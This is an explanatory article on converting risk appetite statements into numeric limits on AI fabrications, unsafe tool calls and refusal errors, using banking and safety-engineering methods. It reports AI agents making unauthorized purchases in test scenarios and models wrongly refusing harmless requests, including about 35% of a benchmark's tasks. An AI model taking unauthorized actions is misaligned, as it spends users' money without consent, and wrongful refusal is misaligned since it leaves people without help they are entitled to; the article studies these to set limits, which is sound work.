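# Turning Risk Appetite Statements into Numeric Limits on AI Misbehavior

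## What is a risk appetite statement, and what makes a limit on AI misbehavior numeric?

A risk appetite statement is a document in which an organization's board states how much risk, and which kinds, it will accept in pursuit of its aims. Much of the guidance on writing one comes from banking, though public bodies and ordinary companies write them too. Boards now have to decide what to include about AI systems that answer customers, write code or spend money. Kolich (2025), in *IMHO*, a column for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, advised them to use their existing statement instead of creating a new process. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, similarly wrote in its examiner framework for AI that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI, since AI adds to or changes risks in categories they already manage, such as operational,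 compliance and credit risk.

A risk appetite statement may be a single sentence: "We have a low appetite for customer harm from AI." Suppose the board of a pharmacy chain adopts this statement, and the chain's website has an assistant that answers questions about medicines. One team blocks every question about doses because a wrong dose can put someone in hospital. Another team loosens the assistant's restrictions because a parent who can't get an answer late at night will guess the dose, which is more dangerous than letting the assistant answer. Both teams are competent, and both can use the board's statement to justify their decision, because it doesn't define which harms count or how many are too many.

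Each team has in effect picked a number without writing it down. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) observes that AI developers also define the risk they accept implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, in a way that most outsiders cannot interpret. A limit is numeric when someone who wasn't involved in setting it can count the bad events, divide by the number of opportunities for them, and tell whether the system has exceeded the limit.

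### Capacity, appetite, limit, profile

The usual definitions come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which the Financial Stability Board, an international body, wrote mainly for very large banks. The definitions apply to AI with little change.

Risk capacity is the most risk an organization can carry before it breaches its obligations or runs out of resources. For the pharmacy chain, that might be the point at which its regulator suspends its license. Risk appetite is the amount and kinds of risk the chain chooses to accept within that capacity, and a prudent board sets it below the maximum. A risk limit is a measurable ceiling that allocates part of the appetite to one business line, system or type of event, so the website assistant and the dispensing robots each get a share. The risk profile is an assessment of how much risk the chain is running at a given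 moment, which managers compare with the limits.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chain has applied all its controls. ISO 31073, the international standard for risk vocabulary, which India republished unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), notes that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. A statement about appetite has to specify whether it covers risk before controls or after them. The UK Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021) explains why: an organization that wants to avoid risk before controls must avoid almost any decision with an uncertain outcome, while one that caps residual risk can go ahead if it has assurance that its controls hold. (The UK government deleted the note in July 2026 as out of date, as govukdiff (2026), a log of changes to government web pages, records. The point stands without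 it.)

For AI the difference can be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports how often AI agents caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in tests using office tasks full of deliberate traps. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 18.8% of cases on its own and in 8.0% when it had a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. Sol would therefore meet a 10% limit only if it were measured with the policy in place.

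These definitions leave out "tolerance", a common term that sources define in incompatible ways. ISO 31073 defines it as an organization's readiness to bear residual risk. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI framework, uses nearly the same definition and leaves each organization to choose its own level. COSO, a committee of US accounting and audit bodies whose risk framework is a standard reference for companies, defines tolerance as the acceptable variation in performance around an objective, which is closer to the engineering tolerance of a machined part. The Government Finance Function observed that people often use "appetite" and "tolerance" interchangeably, and defined an "optimal" position to aim for and a "tolerable" one to put up with. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* treats tolerance as belonging to society as a whole. The Financial Stability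 Board noted this inconsistency and, for clarity, kept only "appetite" and "limit", which is sensible for AI as well.

### Three kinds of misbehavior

A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is an output that states something false or unsupported as fact. For example, an airline's chatbot might tell a customer about a 90-day refund rule that does not exist. Even in a case this simple, someone has to decide what to count. OpenAI reports two measures for GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors: whether a response contains any error, and whether it repeats the particular error the user complained about. Under the first measure, a wrong middle initial counts as an error even if the rest of the answer is sound.

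An unsafe tool call is an unauthorized or harmful action that an AI agent takes through software, such as buying a plane ticket when someone only asked it to compare prices. In the same office tests, with the written policy in place, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the relevant cases and took destructive actions in 0.0%. OpenAI also gives an overall rate of 3.0%, which helps in comparing models. It is nearly useless as a limit because it combines very different kinds of actions, and a company may be able to reverse a purchase but not recover a deleted database.

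A system can make two kinds of refusal error. It can comply with a request it should have refused, such as one for help writing a convincing message to defraud a pensioner (a missed refusal), or refuse a request it should have answered (a wrongful refusal). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that can trigger a wrongful refusal, in which a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program but sounds violent. The paper also explains that reducing missed refusals can increase wrongful ones, because a model trained to reject more harmful requests may also start rejecting harmless ones that resemble them. On the *AOR-Bench* (2026) test set of spoken requests that sound harmful but are not, the model Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%.

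The tension between handling harmful requests safely and answering harmless ones can be avoided. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones, and Anthropic published results on both measures for its Opus 5 model in July 2026. But a company that deploys a given model and can only tighten or loosen its filters will usually face this tension, which divided the pharmacy's two teams.

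The two errors also need separate denominators. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, divides wrongful refusals by the number of harmless prompts and correct refusals by the number of harmful ones. A combined error rate can be low even when a system has no safeguards. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a system that never refuses anything is wrong only 0.1% of the time and would meet a combined limit of 1%.

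The missed-refusal rate also depends on what counts as a miss. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts responses into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and counts a failure only when the model produces unsafe content. Under that scheme, a model that answers a request for a poison with advice on storing household chemicals safely has not failed. Under RISA, any response to a harmful prompt other than a refusal lowers the score. The same model can therefore have two different but defensible missed-refusal rates.

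### The parts of a limit

A usable limit has seven parts: the event counted, the exposure unit (what the rate is counted against), the severity grade, the period, the confidence required, the owner, and the action taken if the limit is breached. The pharmacy's sentence appears again below with all seven filled in. The numbers are invented, and justified ones would have to be calculated.

> In each calendar month, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's answers about medicines may contain a serious fabrication. A serious fabrication is a statement about doses, interactions or side effects that the approved leaflet does not support and that could leave a customer needing medical care. Pharmacists check a random sample of answers, and the limit is met only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The head of online pharmacy owns the limit. If the measured rate exceeds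 it, the owner switches off answers about doses the same day, sends those questions to a pharmacist, and reports to the board's risk committee within a week.

The severity grade keeps trivial errors from obscuring dangerous ones. A misspelled brand name is a kind of fabrication, and the chain may want a looser limit for such errors, but it should count them separately from the dangerous ones.

The period matters because a rate per answer doesn't reflect how many answers the assistant gives. ISO 31073 defines frequency as the number of events per unit of time. If traffic to the assistant doubles and the rate of serious fabrications per answer stays the same, their frequency doubles. Setting a period also keeps a bad month from being averaged into a good year.

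The confidence level is the part of a numeric limit that people most often leave out. If pharmacists check 1,000 answers and find nothing wrong, they can rule out only error rates above about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, because a system with that true rate would produce a clean sample of that size about one time in twenty. If the measured rate is under the limit but the upper confidence bound is over it, the chain has neither a breach nor proof of compliance, and the remedy is to check more answers.

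Under ISO 31073, the owner must have both accountability and authority, so an analyst who watches a dashboard but cannot switch anything off does not qualify. A 2026 benchmarking study, summarized on Risk.net's *Risk appetite* page, found fragmented accountability for AI risk among banks.

The pharmacy also needs a limit on wrongful refusals. For example, the assistant may wrongly refuse at most 3 in 100 of the medicine questions that a pharmacist would answer at the counter. Otherwise, the team that blocks every question about doses can easily meet the fabrication limit while leaving customers to guess. Having both limits means each team must address the other's concern to satisfy the board.

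### One percent of what?

The exposure unit does more to change the meaning of a limit than any other part. Take an office assistant with 100,000 users, each of whom holds 100 conversations a year, with ten answers in each conversation. If each answer has a chance *p* of containing a fabrication, and the errors are independent, then the chance that *n* answers contain at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 1%, a ten-answer conversation has a 9.6% chance of including a fabrication, and a user is all but certain to meet one within the year. Working backwards from a limit of 1% on each unit gives very different systems:

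| The limit is 1% of... | Highest rate per answer | Fabricated answers in a year |
|---|---|---|
| answers | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| conversations with at least one fabrication | about 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| users who meet at least one in a year | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 |

Independence is a rough assumption because errors tend to cluster. A model that gets a fact wrong early may build on it in later answers. In the extreme case, where every answer is wrong in any conversation that contains an error, a rate of 1% per answer is also 1% per conversation. The true rate for ten-answer conversations therefore lies between 1% and 10%, and finding it requires counting the conversations that contain an error.

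The choice of unit has the same effect in published figures. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rate is seven times higher when counted by user than by message. These figures describe users rather than errors by the AI, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

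A numeric limit also depends on whose requests are in the denominator. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which hands certain sensitive requests to a weaker model, it reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no such handover, according to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when evaluators ran a benchmark of long tasks, the model refused about 35% of them after flagging science questions as biology or cybersecurity. Both figures can be right, because ordinary sessions rarely touch those subjects and the benchmark often did. A company could therefore meet a limit on wrongful refusals across all sessions while its model still wrongly refused many of a biologist's requests.

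### Misbehavior, harm and capability

The limits discussed so far apply to misbehavior, meaning how often the system does the wrong thing. Boards mostly care about harm, meaning injuries, losses and wrongs to people. How much harm an error causes depends on what happens after it. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the pharmacy's answers contains a serious fabrication, 1 customer in 20 acts on it without checking, and 1 in 10 of those needs treatment. That makes one injury per 200,000 answers, or ten a year at two million answers. The chain could halve the injuries by halving the fabrications or by halving the share of customers who act without checking, but the second approach wouldn't change the misbehavior rate.

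A limit on capability concerns what a system could do if someone tried to make it, and reaching the limit normally triggers stronger safeguards. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, identifies capability thresholds as the most common type in developers' frameworks for severe risks. It contrasts them with risk thresholds, which combine the likelihood of a harm with its size, as aviation regulators do when they cap the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Forum prefers capability thresholds because advanced AI has little accident history and may fail in new ways, so nobody can estimate the risk well. That argument is reasonable for engineered pandemics but much weaker for a refund assistant that makes thousands of checkable decisions a day.

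A more capable model can misbehave less often. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the office tests with the written policy in place, its rate of unintended outcomes was 3.0%, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer can't infer from the threshold alone how often the model buys things without asking.

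*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) criticizes developers' frameworks for setting thresholds on what models can do but none on the actual risk. It adds that predictions that rely on words like "significantly" are hard to prove wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades how far developers have moved beyond such words. It gives some credit for pairing a described scenario with a probability, and further credit for putting numbers on both severity and probability. One framework scored 10% on the first criterion and 0% on the second.

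The pharmacy's rewritten statement limits misbehavior, which pharmacists can check by reading answers. A limit on harm would also require the 1 in 20 and 1 in 10 figures, which depend on what customers do after they close the browser. The chain will find that much harder to observe.

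## How do banks turn a board's statement into limits?

In 2011, three years after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board concluded that most large banks still lacked a risk appetite framework that they and their supervisors could measure and act on. In 2013, it published principles for such frameworks to fix this.

The board works with the chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer on a written risk appetite statement, then approves it. Those three executives translate the statement into targets and constraints for each business line, such as cards, mortgages or trading. Each line receives part of the bank's total appetite as its limits, and its managers run the business within them. The chief risk officer separately compares the bank's risk profile with the limits and the appetite, and internal auditors check whether staff spot and report breaches.

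At some banks, senior managers approve the statement and the board only "receives" or "notes" it. According to the Financial Stability Board, boards that approve the statement themselves tend to understand it better. The FSB told supervisors to check board minutes for signs that the board approved the statement without questioning it.

Departments also have to pass information up to the board, because a board can't know what a refunds department can achieve. The Institute of International Finance, an industry body for banks, stressed this in its comments on the draft principles. Portilla (2013), in *IIF Response to FSB's Principles for Effective Risk Appetite Framework*, described a slow process with a lot of "learning by doing" before a bank's boundaries become useful in daily business.

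The principles also describe what makes a good limit. It should be measurable, unambiguous, specific to the bank's portfolio, and based on assumptions about the future rather than last year's results. A bank may look at what its peers do, but it shouldn't simply copy them or adopt the regulator's limit as its own. It also shouldn't set so many limits that monitoring them becomes impractical.

### A worked cascade

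Suppose a bank's board accepts up to $60 million a year in operational losses, which are losses from errors, fraud and failed systems. The executives allocate $20 million of this to retail banking. The head of retail banking allocates $600,000 of that to a single process, in which an AI agent decides whether to refund fees that customers dispute. (All of these figures are invented.)

The bank loses $50 on average when the agent refunds a fee it should have kept, so the budget covers 12,000 mistaken refunds a year. That is 1% of the 1.2 million decisions the agent currently makes each year.

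A "forward-looking" limit here is based on the traffic the bank expects next year. The bank expects 1.5 million decisions, so 12,000 mistakes gives a limit of 0.8%. A limit of 1% would be wrong because it reflects last year's traffic.

| Level | Amount | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bank | $60 million in operational losses a year | Board |
| Retail banking | $20 million a year | Chief executive, risk officer and financial officer |
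| Fee refunds | $600,000 a year | Head of retail banking |
| Red limit | 0.8% of decisions, or 1,000 mistaken refunds a month | Head of refunds, with the risk officer's approval |
| Amber warning | 0.6% of decisions, or 750 mistaken refunds a month | Head of refunds |

Banks commonly use red for the risk limit and amber for a warning level below it. Going over the red level is a breach. The principles don't mention these colors, but they do tell executives to act on exposures that are close to a limit as well as those above it, so a bank has to decide what "close" means.

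The gap between the amber and red thresholds should depend on how long a repair takes. If past faults have raised the error rate by 0.1 percentage points a week, and the team needs two weeks to find and fix one, amber has to be at least 0.2 percentage points below red. With a smaller gap, the error rate may reach red before the team can fix the fault.

Each color also needs an action. At amber, the head of refunds might investigate the cause and double the number of decisions that staff check. At red, the agent no longer pays refunds itself and instead passes its recommendations to a person. The chief risk officer hears about the breach but may not need to take it to the board. Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the officer escalates material breaches that could push the whole bank past its risk appetite, and the refund process accounts for only 1% of the $60 million.

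If this bank adopted a rival's 2% limit on errors, it would lose $1.5 million a year on refunds, two and a half times the budget. The rival may have fewer disputes or smaller fees. A published benchmark of AI errors has the same problem, because it is based on other companies' questions and customers.

Suppose the agent's actual error rate is 1.1%. At next year's volume that would cost $825,000, which is $225,000 over the limit. The head of refunds can pay for improvements or ask for a higher limit. The principles allow a higher limit if the bank as a whole stays within its appetite, for instance because another business line isn't using all of its allocation or the bank has increased its capacity. So the budget can change in response to evidence from a business line, but someone senior has to approve the change, and there is a record of the approval.

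### What the arithmetic leaves out

The refund calculation uses an average loss of $50. If the agent is allowed to pay any amount, one misplaced decimal point could use up most of the year's budget while barely changing the error rate. The bank therefore also needs a cap on each refund, which software can enforce before the money leaves.

The limits for each business line also don't simply add up to the bank's total risk. Portilla objected that the draft principles seemed to treat the total appetite as a cake, where a bigger slice for one business line means a smaller slice for another. In trading, two positions can offset each other, so cutting one may increase the bank's total risk.

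With AI, the more worrying case is the opposite one, where several processes fail together. If ten processes each have a 5% chance of breaching their red limit in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten breach in the same year is about 1 in 10 trillion. If all ten run on the same model, and the only cause of a breach is a bad update that pushes all of them over their limits, the chance is 5%. The Financial Stability Board told banks to consider correlated risks across business lines and to include suppliers outside their direct control. Both points apply to a bank that runs several business lines on a model rented from an AI developer.

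### Risks that share a unit, and risks that don't

The cascade works best for credit risk and market risk, because both are measured in money. If a bank lends $100 million, expects 2% of it to default, and expects to lose 40% of whatever defaults, its expected loss is $800,000. It can add that to the expected loss on another portfolio and compare the total with its earnings. A trading desk might have a daily "value at risk" limit of $10 million at 99%, which means the bank's model must predict losses below $10 million on 99 days out of 100. The bank reprices its positions every day, so the desk soon knows its gains and losses, and the bank can check the model by counting the days on which losses were larger than predicted.

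A value-at-risk limit doesn't cap how much the desk can lose on the worst day in a hundred, which is one reason the principles also call for stress tests.

The method works much less well for conduct risk, the risk that a bank treats its customers badly. The bank can estimate what it would pay in fines and compensation, but that estimate leaves out what customers lose. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a $50 refund and the customer gives up, the bank is $50 better off. A team with only a loss budget could therefore get back under its limit by making the agent refuse more refunds, and every report to the board would show an improvement.

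It is even harder to set a numeric limit for reputational damage, because a bank can't measure its reputation in units. One widely shared screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer may do more damage than a thousand small, unnoticed errors.

For risks that are hard to quantify, the Financial Stability Board asked for qualitative statements explaining why the bank accepts or avoids them, along with boundaries or indicators that someone can monitor. Limits on these risks should still be measurable, if only through a qualitative assessment. A bank might track complaints per 1,000 accounts, the share of complaints that an ombudsman upholds, or the number of customers who cancel a product soon after buying it, and set amber and red levels for each.

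Indicators like these are proxies, and they can improve for bad reasons. For example, complaints can fall because the bank has hidden the complaints form, even if customers are no happier.

AI lets banks avoid part of this problem. Conversations in a branch leave little record, so a bank has to infer from complaints how its staff behaved. With a chatbot, the bank can draw a random sample of transcripts, have trained reviewers read them, and count how many customers got misleading advice or a wrongful refusal, including those who never complained. Reviewers will disagree about some cases, but this count is still much closer to what the board cares about than a complaints figure.

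### What "zero tolerance" can mean

Many people find it odd to talk about an "appetite" for mistreating customers. Portilla noted that, for this reason, some firms prefer the word "tolerance" for operational and reputational risks. Boards often go further and declare zero tolerance for fraud, discrimination or breaking the law.

Read literally, this is a limit that a large bank is certain to breach. With tens of thousands of employees and millions of customers, some fraud will happen unless the bank stops doing business. The phrase can still usefully mean that no business plan may depend on the behavior, however profitable it is. It can also mean that the bank investigates every confirmed case instead of waiting for cases to accumulate. For an AI agent, this amounts to a red limit of one event, with amber at a near miss, such as an unauthorized payment that a filter caught before it went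 through.

A limit of one event rewards teams for not looking. Suppose a chatbot gives discriminatory advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A team that reviews 100 conversations a month has about a 1% chance of finding a case, while a team that reviews 10,000 has a 63% chance. The team that checks more will usually be in breach, even though its chatbot is no worse. A board that wants zero tolerance therefore has to set the amount of checking too, and shouldn't leave that choice to the team whose record is at stake.

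### Impact tolerances

UK regulators require a different kind of limit, which starts with the services customers use. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, banks and other large financial firms must identify their important business services, such as making payments or giving people access to their savings. For each service, they set an impact tolerance, the maximum tolerable level of disruption. The tolerance must include a length of time and can include other measures, such as the number of customers affected. Firms had until March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

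An ordinary limit restricts how often something goes wrong, while an impact tolerance assumes that something has gone wrong and restricts how bad the result may get. A bank therefore can't argue that an outage is unlikely. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, places the limit at the point where disruption would cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the integrity of markets.

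Regulators designed this kind of limit for services that stop working, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot that keeps running and gives wrong answers. Suppose a bank decides that harm becomes intolerable once its assistant has misled 1,000 customers about the deadline for disputing a fraudulent payment. The assistant answers 4,000 questions a day on the subject, each from a different customer, and a faulty update makes 1 in 20 answers wrong. That misleads 200 customers a day, so the bank has five days to notice the fault and stop it. If the bank reviews transcripts only once a month, it could find the fault weeks too late, even if the assistant's average error rate for the year looks acceptable.

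A rate limit and an impact tolerance serve different purposes, and a bank that uses AI with customers could use both. The tolerance is especially useful for deciding how often to check.

### Is risk appetite a flawed concept?

Norman Marks, a former chief audit executive who writes about risk management, objects that there is no single "amount" of risk for an organization to have an appetite for, since nobody can sensibly add the chance of a fatal accident to the chance of a bad debt. He adds that people take risks to gain something, so a manager can't judge whether a decision is good from a ceiling on risk that ignores the reward. And a board may review its statement once a year, while staff take risks every day, mostly without consulting it.

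The first objection applies at the top of the cascade, because a single total makes sense for financial losses but very little sense for a mixture of losses, insults and broken laws. It doesn't apply at the bottom, where a limit covers one type of event in one process. Mistaken refunds and discriminatory answers can each have a limit without being added together.

Defenders of risk appetite can reply that it does consider reward, since the Financial Stability Board wanted the statement tied to the bank's strategy and wanted frameworks to evaluate opportunities as well as restrain excessive risk-taking. If the refund agent costs $825,000 in mistakes but saves $5 million in staff time, the bank can raise its limit. This reply is only partly convincing, because a team that sees a red light on a dashboard will usually try to turn it off before asking whether the limit was too strict. When setting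 a limit, it helps to write down the benefits the bank would lose by enforcing it.

Marks's point about daily decisions is much weaker for AI than for people. A loan officer can weigh the risks and rewards of an unusual case. The refund agent will make 1.5 million decisions under the settings and instructions the bank gave it, so someone has to settle the trade-off in advance, and it is better to do that openly with a number.

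### What bank supervisors say about AI

In June, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks. So far regulators have produced questions and principles, but no common misbehavior rate.

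Model risk is the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because its quantitative models are wrong or misused. For fifteen years, the main US text on it was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. US banking agencies replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and that the OCC announced to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that explains rejections to them. It is also unenforceable, since supervisors won't criticize a bank for departing from it.

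The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. Banking regulators promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

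The OCC's examiner framework of November 2026 fills some of the gap. It calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. Its main idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure, not with the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

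*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says banks may set their thresholds according to consequences, autonomy and expected variability, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Monitoring both suits the refund agent, which needs a cap on single payments as well as an error rate. But the wording is "may" throughout, and the framework sets no enforceable requirements, so it can't oblige a bank to keep fabrications or unsafe tool calls below a particular rate.

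Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own examination material in September. The material consists of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The UK has mostly relied on existing rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, cover AI models at banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI, and pointed to existing duties such as delivering good outcomes for retail customers. Neither set of rules specifies an error rate for AI.

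CPS 230, the Australian prudential regulator's standard on operational risk, took effect in July 2025 and applies whether or not a process uses AI. Boards must approve tolerance levels for critical operations, including the longest disruption and greatest data loss they would accept, and the minimum level of service while a backup is running. As with the UK's impact tolerances, each institution has to choose its own numbers, and they concern disruption more than wrong answers.

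Singapore has addressed AI more directly. In October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that boards and senior managers should set a clear risk appetite as part of their oversight. Institutions have until October 2027 to meet the first expectations and until October 2028 to meet the rest. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the other key expectations, which are to manage risks across the AI life cycle and from third parties, and to apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk. None of these expectations is expressed as a rate, and each institution decides how to meet them.

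The authority plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. In July 2026 it published a white paper with banks and technology firms on a system of checkpoints, described in Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Before an agent acts, a checkpoint verifies and records the proposed action, to help keep it within the agent's mandate and risk limits. A checkpoint could stop the refund agent from paying out $50,000, but it would let through a $50 refund to a customer who wasn't owed one, because that payment is within the mandate. The bank would still need an error rate to know how often this happens.

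## How do safety engineers derive a failure rate from a tolerable level of harm?

A bank can start from a sum of money it is willing to lose, but engineers who design chemical plants and railways often have to start from the probability of a fatal accident that they will tolerate. They then estimate how often something will threaten to cause such an accident, and calculate how often the device meant to prevent it can be allowed to fail. The same arithmetic works for AI. Showing that software meets the resulting figure is much harder, and engineers were arguing about that long before language models existed.

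### How much risk of death is tolerable?

The usual British figures come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator of workplace safety, explained how it makes decisions. Its framework has three regions:

| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, apart from exceptional cases |
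| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing beyond existing good practice |

The stricter limit for the public applies to people who have a risk imposed on them, such as a plant's neighbors. For comparison, HSE put a person's total risk of dying at about 1 in 100 per year, averaged over a lifetime.

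HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, a rate about one-twentieth of the limit. In practice, the duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) usually determines how far risk must be reduced. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the Court of Appeal's 1949 definition, under which the owner of a mine or factory must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop only when these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

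Suppose a machine guard costs £150,000 and would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over its lifetime. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so the guard's expected benefit is about £100,000. The guard would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to install it under the ALARP test, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate.

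Banks use limits differently. The head of refunds can allow up to 12,000 mistaken refunds a year and has no duty to reduce the number further. If the pharmacy chain followed HSE's approach, it would have to stay under 1 serious fabrication in 1,000 answers and also ask whether a better model or an extra check could lower the rate further at a reasonable cost. It would have to ask again whenever a new model came out.

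HSE also looks beyond averages. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, which is below the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE has a separate criterion for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. AI raises both concerns. The average rate of dangerous medical answers can be low even when the rate is high for people who write in a second language, and one faulty update can reach every user at once.

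HSE describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. In 2025, it said that it was moving the framework to new web pages and didn't intend to change its principles.

### From a tolerable accident to a SIL

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have their own versions. Under the standard, engineers start with equipment that could hurt someone, such as a boiler and its controls, then identify each hazard and estimate its risk. If the risk is too high, they can add a safety function, such as cutting off the fuel when the pressure rises too far. The function's safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how reliably it must work.

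Redmill (2000), a safety consultant, sets out the standard's bands in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*:

| SIL | Used on demand: chance of failing when needed | In continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
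| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column is for functions that are needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The right-hand column is for functions that are needed more often or all the time, such as controlling a train's speed. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A function that is needed once a year and fails 1 time in 10,000 will let through one accident in 10,000 years, or about one in 100 million hours.

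Now take a tank that could explode if its pressure gets too high. The figures are invented.

1. The company will tolerate an explosion with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. Its engineers cautiously assume that an explosion would always kill the same worker, so this is also that worker's annual risk of death from the tank. It is a hundredth of HSE's limit for workers, which leaves room for the other hazards the worker faces.
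2. A pressure controller sticks once every five years, or 0.2 times a year.
3. A mechanical relief valve should then release the pressure, but it fails one time in ten. The pressure therefore gets past the valve 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 times a year.
4. An automatic shutdown has to stop nearly all of those cases. It may fail with a probability of 0.00001 ÷ 0.02 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 demands. That is SIL 3.

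For the last step, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* gives the general rule that engineers can calculate the required probability of failure from the tolerable hazard rate and how often the function has to act.

The result is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it. If a single blocked pipe could disable both the relief valve and the shutdown, the engineers can't count on the valve. The shutdown's maximum allowed failure probability then falls to 0.00005, which is in the SIL 4 range.

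The calculation also changes if the controller sticks every day. A broken shutdown would then face a demand within a day, and the relief valve would last only about ten days on average, so the accident rate would be almost the same as the shutdown's failure rate. Dividing 1 in 100,000 per year by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.1 failures per billion hours, which is SIL 4 in the right-hand column.

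### Random and systematic failure

A relief valve can fail because it corrodes or a spring breaks. No one can predict when a particular valve will fail, but a manufacturer can watch thousands of them and measure how often they fail. Engineers call this kind of failure random. They can combine the failure rates of valves, sensors and relays to estimate the rate for a whole system.

Software failures are systematic, which means they come from mistakes in the specification, design or code rather than from wear. If a program mishandles February 29, every copy will fail on that date, so installing a second copy as a backup won't help. Redmill argues that engineers can't use probabilistic methods to analyze such mistakes, and that gaining high confidence through testing would take too long to be practical.

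IEC 61508 therefore lets software developers meet a SIL through the rigor of their work, without measuring a failure rate. The SIL itself still comes from the risk calculation. At SIL 1, developers need sound basic engineering, including documented decisions, thorough checking and independent assessment. Higher SILs call for more demanding techniques, such as mathematical proofs that code meets its specification.

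The distinction is not sharp. *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) points out that how often software fails depends on its inputs. A mistake in the code is always present, but nobody knows when an input will trigger it. As long as the mix of inputs stays the same, it makes sense to talk about a failure rate, even one that is hard to measure.

### Objections to SILs for software

In *Safety Integrity Levels*, a set of University of Glasgow lecture notes, Johnson calls the reasoning circular. Engineers follow a recommended process because they can't measure the failure rate, but without a failure rate they can't tell whether the process worked. Redmill similarly objects that teams that have followed the SIL 2 process often claim their product's failure rate is within the SIL 2 limit, when following the process is evidence only that they worked carefully.

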